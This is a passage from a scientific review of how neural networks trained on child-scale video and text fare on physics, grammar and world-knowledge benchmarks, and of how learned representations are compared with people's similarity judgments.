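The test used 506 pairs of realistic computer-generated videos from IntPhys 2. The videos cover the principles that objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not occupy the same space. In some videos, the camera moves.

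| Network | Training video | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the web | 52 |
| Masked autoencoder | SAYCam | 53 |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 54 |
| People | none | 96 |

With 506 pairs, the standard error is about two points, so the differences between the networks mean little. The scores are also slightly inflated, because the team reported each network's best result across several context lengths. By this test, V-JEPA learned no physics from SAYCam. But V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 3,600 times as much video and did no better, so the small amount of data can't be the main explanation.

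Su and colleagues suggest that children may need to connect what they see with their own movements, which SAYCam doesn't record, but they accept that more footage of the same kind might also help. A year later, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* reported results for V-JEPA trained on BabyView's 868 hours. By the end of training, the model scored close to 50% on the Physical Concepts videos and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

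### Where the surprise occurs

The BabyView study also asked whether a network's surprise is in the right place. If a ball vanishes in one corner of the picture, the error there may be tiny compared with small errors elsewhere, so an average over the frame could hide it. The researchers marked the patches and moments at which each impossible video visibly differed from its possible partner. They then calculated the score twice, once over the whole frame and once over only the marked patches:

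$$S=E_{\text{impossible}}-E_{\text{possible}}$$

Here $E$ is the average prediction error, and a positive score is correct.

Early in training, the local and global scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). Both were right on 47 pairs and both wrong on 60, while only the local score was right on 24 and only the global score on 19. Accuracy was therefore 47% for the local score and 44% for the global score, so scoring locally did not reveal physical knowledge that the global average had hidden. By the end of training, the two scores disagreed on only about 11% of pairs, but accuracy was still close to chance.

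Local scoring can also show that a good result is misleading. On a test of whether objects move along continuous paths, V-JEPA trained on SAYCam scored about 80% when the study measured prediction errors across the whole frame, but only 54% when it measured them just where the path broke. Most of its apparent success came from errors elsewhere in the frame. A larger network trained on web video improved from 68% to 73% under the same change.

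These comparisons are not entirely fair to the child-trained networks. The BabyView network saw about 2.7 million short clips during training, counting repeats, compared with over 400 million for V-JEPA 2. The child-trained networks were also several times smaller.

Even with web-scale training, though, a good score doesn't necessarily mean that a network keeps track of hidden objects. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball from the highest-scoring version of V-JEPA 2 and compared its prediction for the hidden area with two embeddings, one of a scene with the ball and one without. The prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases just after the ball disappeared, but in 0% about a quarter of a second later. The same network scored 84.2% on the original IntPhys, which is largely about hidden objects.

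The result depends partly on how much of the rest of the picture the network is given. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the remaining picture, as in V-JEPA 2's own training, this version kept track of the ball for about 1.1 seconds. Further training on ordinary video could also extend how long a smaller version kept track of it, so predicting embeddings doesn't rule out object permanence. But some kinds of extra training raised the IntPhys score to around 90% while leaving the network unable to keep track of a ball in a box. Scores on such a benchmark, whether low or high, therefore don't directly measure the expectation that infants seem to have.

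### Does a better learning rule close the data gap?

Aw and colleagues' results are good evidence that the learning rule matters more than the amount of video for predicting short events. Their network succeeded when trained on the same BabyView footage on which V-JEPA 2 failed. V-JEPA 2 needed web-scale data to reach 96% on that test, and their network came close with 868 hours. The BabyView version of V-JEPA 2 was not simply badly trained, since a linear probe on its embeddings reached 53% on ImageNet, about as good as the best headcam networks in Long and colleagues' study.

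However, the test is much easier than the ones infants pass. Web-trained V-JEPA 2 networks scored between 91% and 96% on it, yet one scored only 52% on IntPhys 2. A network can therefore predict the next half-second almost perfectly and still show no sign of expecting hidden objects to persist. The Zero-shot World Model might do better on such tests if it had a memory, but its current design can't show this. Aw and colleagues list longer predictions and object permanence as future work.

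The other doubt is about the readouts, which the researchers designed by hand. The network learned from video that the parts of a mug tend to move together, but the researchers decided that things that move together count as one object. They also decided to hold the corners still, and chose how far to push the patch and how much motion to count. Likewise, the network learned to match points between two views, but the researchers supplied the rule that a larger shift means a nearer point. A critic could reasonably say that the network learned about motion and the researchers added the concepts of object and depth.

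Aw and colleagues reply that every test has to tell a system what to do. Simple matching also requires choosing a layer and a way to compare embeddings. They distinguish instructions from examples, and point out that their readout programs contain no labelled answers. They count these programs as innate machinery, along with the network's design and learning rule, and call this position "architectural nativism". They suggest that evolution could have supplied the readouts as compact neural circuits, though a child might also learn them or construct them when needed.

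This position is coherent, but it is closer to nativism than its name suggests. A built-in procedure for finding whatever moves as a unit is close to the core knowledge of objects that Spelke attributes to infants. It contains no facts about mugs or tables, but it determines what kind of thing the learner will look for. The experiments show that such a procedure can work on what a network learns from a child's video, but not that a network would develop or use the procedure unless researchers wrote it.

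The objection is weaker for physical events. There, the program reveals where the hand went and compares the predicted picture with the real one, but it contains no rule that pushed objects move or unsupported ones fall. Those regularities had to come from the video, so they provide better evidence than the object outlines do that child-scale experience is enough to learn something people also know about the world.

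Aw and colleagues also acknowledge that their model doesn't address named categories of objects, relationships or activities. The model can outline two mugs and predict how each will move, but none of its readouts identifies them as the same kind of thing.

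## What language models learn from a child's quantity of text

A model trained only on text has no contact with mugs, but it can learn that people use "mug" in many of the same sentences as "cup". Unlike the Zero-shot World Model, it starts with words that already sort things into kinds. Researchers test such models separately on grammar and on knowledge of the world, and the two kinds of test give very different results.

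### Predicting words and choosing sentences

Small language models mostly learn by predicting either the next word or masked words. A masked-word model receives a passage with some words hidden and predicts them from the words on both sides. Either way, training raises the probability that the model gives to the actual word.

A next-word model also gives a probability to any whole sentence $s$ made of the words $w_1,\dots,w_n$:

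$$\log P(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

For a masked-word model, researchers hide each word in turn and add up the log-probabilities in the same way.

Researchers can test a model's grammar without asking it questions, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences. They write a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect so that only one is acceptable, and check which one the model assigns the higher probability. For example, "The dog near the trees barks" and "The dog near the trees bark" differ only in the last word, so only that word's probability matters. If the model gives "barks" a probability of 0.004 and "bark" 0.001, the log-probabilities differ by $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ in favour of the right sentence, and the model passes. A model that had only learned to match a verb to the nearest noun would fail, because "trees" is plural. Random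 guessing would score 50% on average.

The standard collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. Zorro is similar but uses only words typical of speech to children, so a model doesn't fail just because a word was missing from its training data. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* reports that twenty paid judges saw 335 BLiMP pairs each. Individually they chose the intended sentence close to 90% of the time, and their pooled answers were right 96% of the time.

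### Testing for concepts

Jumelet and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. BLiMP mainly tests formal competence. Three other tests in the BabyLM contest come closer to testing concepts, and they use the same comparison of probabilities.

COMPS tests whether a model applies the properties of a kind to new members of that kind. An item might pair "A dax is a fish. Therefore, a dax has gills" with "A dax is a horse. Therefore, a dax has gills". The model can't have memorised anything about daxes, so it has to have learned that fish have gills and apply this to the invented word. Harder items add a second invented animal as a distraction.

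EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) pairs the same conclusion with two different contexts. "The jar is open" should be more probable after "Ana took the lid off the jar" than after "Ana put the lid on the jar". Because the conclusion is the same in both cases, a preference for common sentences doesn't help a model.

The entity tracking test describes objects going into and out of numbered boxes, then checks whether the model can identify what a box now contains. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's version, in which the model chooses among five continuations, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The wrong continuations include what the box used to hold and what is in the box next to it.

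### One child's transcripts

The smallest models in this line of work learned from what a single child heard. Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, trained networks on the transcripts of Sam's recordings, the same speech from which CVCL learned its words. Without being given category labels, the networks learned word embeddings that separated nouns from verbs, and verbs that take an object from verbs that don't. The embeddings also grouped words by meaning, into categories such as animals and clothing.

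Prediction alone can produce such groups. Most words that can complete "put on your ..." name clothes, and the gap in "What does the ... say?" takes the name of an animal. A network predicts the missing words more easily if it represents all the words that fit one gap by similar lists of numbers, so words that parents use in the same routines end up grouped together.

The networks also assigned a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in some minimal pairs, including pairs that test agreement between words like "this" and the following noun. When the team added Sam's video frames, the networks predicted words in context slightly better, especially nouns and verbs, but the groupings hardly changed.

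Qin, Wang and Lake (2024) checked whether this depended on one boy or one kind of network. In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, they trained six network designs on speech to each of three children and on two comparison datasets. The groupings by grammar and meaning appeared consistently. This is better evidence of convergence than three separate scores on CVCL's test, because networks with different designs, trained on different families' speech, formed the same broad categories.

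The categories are very broad, however. A network can place "duck" near "cow" because parents ask what noise each one makes, without representing anything about wings or milk. It has learned which words people treat alike, and that depends partly on people's concepts. So the networks recovered some of the structure of human concepts from speech, which is a weaker result than forming the concepts from experience of ducks and cows.

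### The BabyLM contest

Most of what researchers know about larger amounts of text comes from the BabyLM contest. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced three tracks in *Call for Papers*. Two required entrants to use supplied collections of 10 million and 100 million words, and the third limited only the amount of text. Later contests let entrants choose their own text within the same limits. In 2025 the organisers introduced the usual limit of ten passes through the text. They also required entrants to submit copies of the model from earlier in training, so that researchers could compare its progress with a child's.

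The winning methods have mostly changed the learning task or the network's design. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, was a masked-word model in which each layer could draw on all the layers below it. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, was trained on both next-word and masked-word prediction. In 2025 the award for language tasks in the small track went to AMLM, which hid words more often if the model predicted them poorly. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from simple to complex, and this was again the most popular approach in 2025. Orders designed by people have not consistently helped. Choosing examples by their effect on the model has worked better, but parents do not choose what they say to children this way.

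By September 2026, a model developed by an AI system had the highest overall score on the public 10-million-word leaderboard. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how their system, Qiushi Engine, read the literature, designed the experiments and trained the models. It used compact restatements of training passages, and later hid more of the nearby words that would reveal an answer. Its best model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team, so the gain from automated research was small.

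### Grammar and world knowledge

The gap between grammar and knowledge of the world appears in every recent set of results. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) gives the separate scores in the table, as percentages, for models within the ten-pass limit. Its own model, RecursiveGPT, runs the text through one block of the network many times, which adds computation but few weights.

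| Model | Words | BLiMP | COMPS | EWoK | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 71.7 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 34.6 |
| AMLM | 10 million | 71.4 | 54.2 | 51.0 | 44.2 |
| RecursiveGPT | 10 million | 72.2 | 53.3 | 52.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 79.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 30.9 |
| RecursiveGPT-Large | 100 million | 80.7 | 60.3 | 55.0 | 32.7 |

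The chance-corrected scores for RecursiveGPT-Large are 61% on BLiMP, 21% on COMPS, 16% on entity tracking and 10% on EWoK. From 10 million words, the models learn a good deal of grammar but show almost none of the world knowledge that EWoK tests.

The best models from before the ten-pass limit scored higher but show the same gap. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, the 2024 version of GPT-BERT scored 81.2% on BLiMP and 54.6% on EWoK after training on 10 million words, and 86.1% and 58.4% after training on 100 million. Most other entries were near chance on EWoK. GPT-BERT's later scores are lower partly because the 2024 version made more than ten passes through its data. The 2024 version also trained on a different mixture of text, two thirds of which came from outside the BabyLM corpus.

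GPT-BERT scored 86% on BLiMP, only a few points below an individual human judge. Some 2025 entries scored about as high on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on web-scale text. The 2025 entries still fell short of both people and Llama on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which each model gets extra training. Web-scale data thus adds little to a model's score on basic grammar but a lot to its ability to work with the meaning of a passage.

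The gap could reflect how hard the tests are. They don't measure knowledge on a common scale, so scores of 80% on one and 55% on another need not mean that a model has learned less about the world than about grammar. But a score near chance is informative on its own when the items are as simple as whether a jar without its lid is open. The test format also can't explain why scores are so much lower on COMPS than on BLiMP, because both use pairs of sentences.

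Gülbahar and colleagues trained standard next-word models of many sizes and found another difference between BLiMP and COMPS. BLiMP scores rose with model size and then levelled off. With 50 or 100 million words of training text, COMPS scores kept rising with size, in some cases after BLiMP scores had stopped. The best standard model trained on 100 million words scored 60.7% on COMPS and had 1.22 billion weights, about ten times as many as GPT-BERT. They suggest that COMPS depends on memorised links between things and their properties, and that a larger network has room for more of these links. A model can apply one agreement rule to every noun, but it has to learn separately that fish have gills and that birds have feathers.

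The entity-tracking scores are much less reliable. GPT-BERT scored higher when trained on 10 million words than on 100 million, which is hard to explain as learning, so Gülbahar and colleagues treat the test with caution. In the 2025 contest, many models' scores started high, dropped and rose again during training.

Qiushi Engine's experiments suggest one reason a model can struggle to track changes in an object's state. When a model reads about a key moving from a drawer to a box, it can often predict the next word from the familiar link between keys and drawers, so training does little to teach it to follow the move. In a controlled task, Qiushi Engine trained small components to select the right answer from a frozen model. The components were almost perfect at matching words and handling swapped roles, but weak at telling an object's earlier state from its later one.

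Charpentier and colleagues mention a 2025 model whose developers divided words at prefixes and suffixes instead of by frequency. They reported improvements of about 20% on EWoK and 40% on entity tracking, so some of the weakness may come from how words are divided before they reach the network. Still, a large gap remains for the newer models in the table.

As part of the contest, Askari and colleagues also compared models with children on one aspect of meaning, the ability to notice when a reply breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being truthful and relevant. Models trained on 100 million words did better than models trained on 10 million, but much worse than children. The models did worst at judging whether a reply gives the right amount of information, which depends on what the listener already knows.

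### Where the grammar runs out

The average BLiMP score can make the models' grammar look more complete than it is. Linguists who believe children need innate knowledge of grammar base their case on rare constructions that children master despite seldom hearing clear examples. This is the "poverty of the stimulus" argument. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) examines whether research on child-scale language models has answered it.

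A standard example is forming a question from "The boy who is smiling is happy". The correct question, "Is the boy who is smiling happy?", moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first "is" would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Both rules work for simple sentences like "The boy is happy", so most of what a child hears fits either one, but only the rule based on sentence structure works in general.

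Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words from CHILDES and found that they tended towards the rule based on word order. On PoSH-Bench, a newer test of constructions like this one, a next-word model trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall and hardly beat chance on forming questions. Increasing the training text to 50 million words didn't improve performance on questions.

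The retrospective also discusses a test that trains a model on examples that fit two rules, then checks which rule it follows. One rule might be about the surface of the sentence, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and the other about its structure, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries to the first BabyLM contest tended to follow the surface rule. The winner in the 100-million-word track had a weak tendency to follow the structural rule.

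This matters for concepts as well as grammar, because generalisation is one of the three ways a concept can match people's. Two learners may agree on every ordinary sentence and still have learned different rules. The rare constructions reveal the difference, much as the white background did for CVCL's concept of a ball.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models do not show whether general-purpose learning is enough for human syntax. Their standard seems fair. They cite research in which children process syntax like adults by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words, so a model that falls short after 100 million words does not do so for lack of text. The models might still catch up with a better method, as happened with physical events in video.

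### Whether images helped

Images have not supplied the missing knowledge in the BabyLM contests, though they might be expected to, since a child hears words while seeing things. The organisers gave entrants to the image track 50 million words of text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million pictures. No entry beat the organisers' own image models in 2024. Only one team entered in 2025, and its model averaged 49.0 on the language tasks, compared with 54.7 and 55.8 for those older models. The text-only GPT-BERT baselines averaged between 57.8 and 63.0.

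These comparisons don't isolate the effect of images. The image models had different designs, and half their text was captions, which contain little conversation or narrative. They also received each picture through a frozen encoder, which Charpentier and colleagues accept may have limited them. Another 2025 study found that training with images lowered grammar scores, and that averaging the resulting model's weights with those of a text-only model reversed part of the drop.

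Gul and colleagues merged the image track into the text tracks for 2026 because it had attracted few entries and none had beaten the baselines. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* announces a separate challenge for models that learn language together with other senses from child-scale data. In the evidence so far, captioned photographs do not make a small language model better at language. That evidence does not settle whether a child's own view would help, since photographs do not show what happened just before or after someone spoke.

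### Is speech to children better training data?

If the simplicity and repetition of parents' speech made it especially good for learning, this would explain part of children's advantage over models.

The best evidence in favour is BabyBERTa, a masked-word model that Huebner and colleagues published in 2021. It had 5 million weights and learned from 5 million words of speech to children. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that it matched RoBERTa, which had 25 times as many weights and had learned from 30 billion words, on Zorro. Huebner and colleagues also found that models trained on speech to children could outperform those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

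Feng, Goodman and Frank reached a different conclusion in 2024. They trained models on about 29 million words from CHILDES and compared them with similar models trained on Wikipedia, synthetic conversations or the BabyLM mixture. The CHILDES models were only slightly worse than the others on Zorro, but far worse on tests of how well a model's similarities between word meanings match people's judgments. The word-similarity result matters more here because similarity is part of what makes a concept human-like.

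*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared training on speech to children with training on Wikipedia across a wider range of conditions. It covered English, French and German, and tested both next-word and masked-word models on three sets of minimal pairs. The results were inconsistent, and the models trained on Wikipedia did better on many of the tests. English next-word models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP with either source.

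Some results do favour training on speech to children. Salhan and colleagues trained models on such speech in five languages, ordering it based on how children acquire grammar, and these models beat models trained on Wikipedia by over 10%. Bunzeck and colleagues found that models trained on German speech to children learned syntax less well than models trained on books, but did somewhat better on some tests of individual words.

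BabyBERTa's success is therefore probably due in large part to the test. Zorro's vocabulary comes from speech to children, so those words appear often, and in simple sentences, in the training data of a model trained on such speech. This makes Zorro a reasonable test of what a child might know, but poorly suited to comparing how well different texts teach grammar. Across the later studies, speech to children seems adequate for learning basic grammar but not generally better than other text, and it seems worse for learning word meanings.

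Bazin and colleagues also argue that if these models learned as infants do, changing the share of speech addressed to children should change the results. It has no consistent effect, so they infer that infants and language models work differently. This inference is plausible but not secure, because psychologists disagree about how much infants depend on speech addressed to them. Parents' speech may also help mainly through what accompanies it, such as pointing or a shared view of the object, which transcripts don't record.

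### Training with replies

Children talk back, and adults respond to what they say. Some researchers have tried to give small models something similar.

In their dialogue study, Padovani and colleagues trained a next-word model on 10 million words of CHILDES conversation, cut into groups of three turns. They then trained it further in two ways. For preference training, they took 18,000 caregiver remarks and taught the model to prefer the child's real reply to a random one. For reward training, the model wrote its own replies, and a larger language model helped score them. The team tried four rewards, including one for using the same words as the larger model's reply and one for having a similar meaning. The table gives percentages, and for reward training it shows the range across all four rewards.

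| Test | After conversation only | After preference training | After reward training | Next-word baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the real reply | 64.3 | 68.4 | 60.6–63.7 | 58.1 |
| BLiMP | 56.1 | 55.6 | 55.1–56.4 | 72.2 |
| Zorro | 65.5 | 64.8 | 62.5–65.2 | 77.7 |
| COMPS | 51.6 | 51.5 | 50.7–51.6 | not given |
| EWoK | 50.2 | 50.1 | 49.6–50.8 | 51.9 |
| Entity tracking | 30.7 | 32.7 | 16.2–36.0 | 28.1 |

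Preference training made the model better at recognising a fitting reply, which is close to what it was trained to do, but didn't improve its grammar or world knowledge. Reward training made the model slightly worse at choosing replies. Changing the reward moved the same model's entity-tracking score from below chance to well above it but barely changed its EWoK score, which is another reason to distrust the entity-tracking test.

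The 2025 contest had a separate track for training with a teacher model. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories, and a Llama model rated them for coherence, readability and creativity. After less than a million words of this practice, the small model's storytelling and entity tracking had improved about as much as they would have with ordinary training on far more text. It also retained its grammatical ability. But no entry in this track outperformed the best text-only models.

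Even a clear success would need careful interpretation, because the teachers had learned from web-scale text, and their ratings and corrections carry human judgements that the small model could never have found in its own data. Children also learn from parents who have far more experience than they do, so this setup is not unrealistic, but it is less useful for finding out which concepts a learner reaches by itself.

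### What text alone can carry

Text carries information about concepts in at least two ways. Words for similar things tend to appear near the same words, and this pattern was enough to separate animals from clothing in the transcripts of one child's life. Text also states facts directly, so a model can read that a whale is a mammal and apply to whales what it has read about mammals. COMPS tests something like this second way of learning, and models improve on it slowly as their training text grows from 10 to 100 million words.

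People leave much unsaid because everyone present can see it or already knows it. A parent says "put the lid on" far more often than "the jar is closed now because its lid is on". Trillions of words of training text contain enough stories, instructions and explanations for a model to reconstruct much of this unstated knowledge. Apparently, either 100 million words contain too few of these, or a model trained on that amount can't yet make use of them.

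The clearest gap is in everyday physical knowledge. GlobalPIQA tests whether a model can pick out the sensible action or use of an object. Guessing would score 37.5% on the English version, which mixes questions with two and four options. The ten models that Yang and colleagues list from the 2026 leaderboard scored between 36.1% and 40.7%. By contrast, Aw and colleagues' network learned from 868 hours of video that a pushed object moves and an unsupported one falls. The tests are too different to compare directly, but some regularities seem easy to learn from video and very hard to learn from a small amount of text.

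Models trained on this little text also seem unable to learn a new task reliably from their input alone, as large models can. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing the extra training for GLUE with prompts that contained no solved examples, but they kept the training because they concluded that models trained on so little text don't reliably develop the ability to learn from their input. They cite research in which the internal mechanism for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child can extend a new word after a few examples, so children and these models generalise very differently.

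### How generous the comparison is

The contest's conditions favour the models in some ways. Ten passes through 100 million words come to a billion words of reading, about 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. The organisers suggested that children's memories of what they have heard serve the same purpose as repeated passes, but Bazin and colleagues object that they offered no support for this idea. Extra passes can also lower scores, as they did when Gülbahar and colleagues gave standard models more passes to match the computation RecursiveGPT used.

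A model trained within the word limit can also benefit indirectly from much more text. The 2024 version of GPT-BERT stayed within the limit, but a third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and stories written by a much larger language model that had been trained on web-scale text.

Entrants also know most of the tests in advance. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from a similar contest, which limited the training data to 102 million words but did not limit the number of passes through it. One part tested knowledge of how Chinese characters are built and pronounced. The winning team added 6.8 million words of facts about characters and made 60 passes through the data. Its model scored 91.6% on that part, while the organisers' small baselines scored between 50.7% and 52.5%. The model applied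 what it had learned about pronunciation to pairs of characters it had not been taught, but its knowledge of how characters are built depended mostly on which facts the team had supplied. On general language understanding it scored 60.0%, slightly above the best small baseline's 57.7%.

The BabyLM organisers hold back some tests until two weeks before the deadline so that entrants have little time to tune their models to them. COMPS was one of these tests in 2025, but it was public by 2026.

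These advantages make a good score weaker evidence about children. A model's score of 86% on BLiMP after many passes through carefully chosen text shows that the text contains enough information for much of basic grammar, but not that a child could extract it from one hearing. The same advantages make the low scores more informative. Teams of researchers, and now an automated research system, have had repeated access to the data and a reason to raise the average, yet the models have still learned little of what EWoK tests. However, the models never had the sight, touch and chance to experiment through which a child might learn that an open jar has no lid on it. The low scores are therefore evidence against learning such concepts from this much text with current methods, but not against learning them from a child's whole experience.

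## How similar the learned concepts are to human ones

Accuracy scores mostly test whether a network sorts things into the same categories as people. Researchers compare the network's whole pattern of similarities with people's to test whether it also represents the same things as similar.

### Comparing similarities

Suppose people rate how alike four objects are, from 0 to 1, and a network has learned from a kitchen where the cup and the bowl are both blue. The network's embeddings give the following cosine similarities.

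| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and mug | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cup and bowl | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mug and bowl | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bowl and shoe | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cup and shoe | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mug and shoe | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. The network's choice is the object left out of the pair it treats as most similar. A cup, a mug, a bowl and a shoe make four possible triplets. In the three that include the shoe, both people and the network leave out the shoe. Given the cup, the mug and the bowl, people leave out the bowl but the network leaves out the mug. They therefore agree on 75% of the triplets, compared with 33% for guessing.

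Another method is to correlate the two columns of the table. The correlation here is 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Neighbour overlap ignores the sizes of the numbers. For each object $i$, the researchers list its $k$ most similar objects in each system, $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$, and work out what share of the lists is the same:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

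With $k=1$, the nearest neighbour of both the mug and the bowl is the cup, and the shoe's is the bowl, for both people and the network. Only the cup's nearest neighbour differs between them, so the overlap is again 75%.

The correlation is 0.84 even though the network represents a cup as more similar to a bowl than to a mug. It is high mainly because crockery is so unlike a shoe. Without the shoe, the correlation across the three remaining pairs is only 0.05. A high correlation across many kinds of object can therefore mean that a network has learned the broad categories correctly but little else.

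### Agreement that arises by chance

Even unrelated networks can get a high similarity score. A popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), treats each network's table of similarities between pictures as a list of numbers, adjusts it for averages and takes the cosine between the two lists. The tables include every picture's similarity to itself, which is always high. In networks with very long embeddings, the embeddings of different pictures tend to have little in common, so these self-similarities dominate the tables and are enough to make any two of them look alike.

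Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average score when someone shuffles the pictures so that the two tables no longer correspond:

$$\text{chance CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions the networks use. If both networks spread their information evenly over 200 dimensions, 1,024 shuffled pictures would still give a score of about 0.20. With 400 dimensions, the score would be 0.39. The chance level for neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$ for any network, which is just under 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures.

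Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair has far more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

Untrained networks are also a useful check because they can score as similar before they have learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones. A score of 0.8 between two trained models might therefore come from their shared design. They also found that 14 trained models were more alike on reasoning problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those most of them solved (0.830), though the pattern reversed for mathematics. Similar embeddings are therefore not a sign that the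 models have understood something correctly.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These problems matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that networks represent things more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because they are all modelling the same world. Their main evidence came from comparing vision models and language models on the same captioned pictures. Better language models' embeddings of the captions more closely matched the vision models' embeddings of the pictures.

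Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated this comparison with a correction for chance. They shuffled the captions many times, recomputed the best match across layers each time, and found the score $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

so a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.17 if shuffling often gives 0.40.

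Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned pictures. Before calibration, CKA rose steadily with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45. The correlation for another measure of the whole arrangement fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how the whole collection is laid out. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

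*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), one of two replies from autumn 2026, argues that the earlier comparison mixed up two differences between its measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these differences, the researchers linked all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counted the links that two models shared. This measure covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances, and it kept its upward trend after calibration. When they also required the distances to agree, the trend weakened for both neighbours and trees. On their account, models converge on which items are related, at every scale, but much less on how far apart the items are.

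Shi and colleagues found that this tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap, because about 88% of the links that two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour.

Shi and colleagues object mainly to the calibration. As models grow, the chance level for the best-matching layer can rise faster than the real score, and subtracting it then removes a trend that might be genuine. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the score for the best-matching layer changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the raw score rose more than the chance level, the trend fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

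That seems right, though their own results also show that all these trends are fragile. The original comparison cut off extreme values in the embeddings before any measurements. Without this step, the trends in one family reversed at the middle layer for both neighbour overlap and CKA.

The remaining agreement is also small. Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models, trained on web-scale data, with each other rather than with people. On 256 pictures, a typical pair of models shared about 9% of each picture's ten nearest neighbours, where chance is 4%. On 16,384 pictures, the share fell to 0.85%. That is still about 14 times chance, but the models disagreed about nearly all the closest neighbours.

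### Child-trained networks compared with people

Few studies directly compare child-trained networks with people's similarity judgments. The clearest covers CVCL, the network that learned words from Sam's 61 hours of video. *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared CVCL and eight web-trained networks with people on seven tasks, scoring how closely each network's pattern of responses matched people's rather than how often it was right.

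For the tasks with words and pictures, they compared the share of people who chose each picture with the share that the network would give it. If $h_{ti}$ is the share of people who chose picture $i$ on question $t$, and $m_{ti}$ is the network's match between the word and that picture, the score is

$$D=\min_{\beta}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i h_{ti}\log\frac{h_{ti}}{q_{ti}},\qquad q_{ti}=\frac{e^{\beta m_{ti}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta m_{tj}}}$$

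A lower score is better, and 0 means the proportions are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the network favors its top choice, and the researchers use the value that gives the network its best score. If half of a group of three-year-olds choose the shark when they hear "swordfish", a network scores better by giving both pictures similar probabilities than by giving nearly all the probability to the swordfish.

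Two other tasks used only pictures and were scored by the correlation between similarity tables, so higher is better. One compared the networks with 73 infants aged 4, 10 and 14 months. The infants saw pairs of pictures, and the researchers treated unequal looking times as a sign that an infant found the two pictures different. The other used THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects with millions of odd-one-out choices by adults. To estimate how well a perfect network could do, the team split the participants in half and compared the halves.

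| Task | Better score | CVCL | CLIP (base version) | Untrained network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers looking at one of two named pictures | lower | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.087 | 0.010 |
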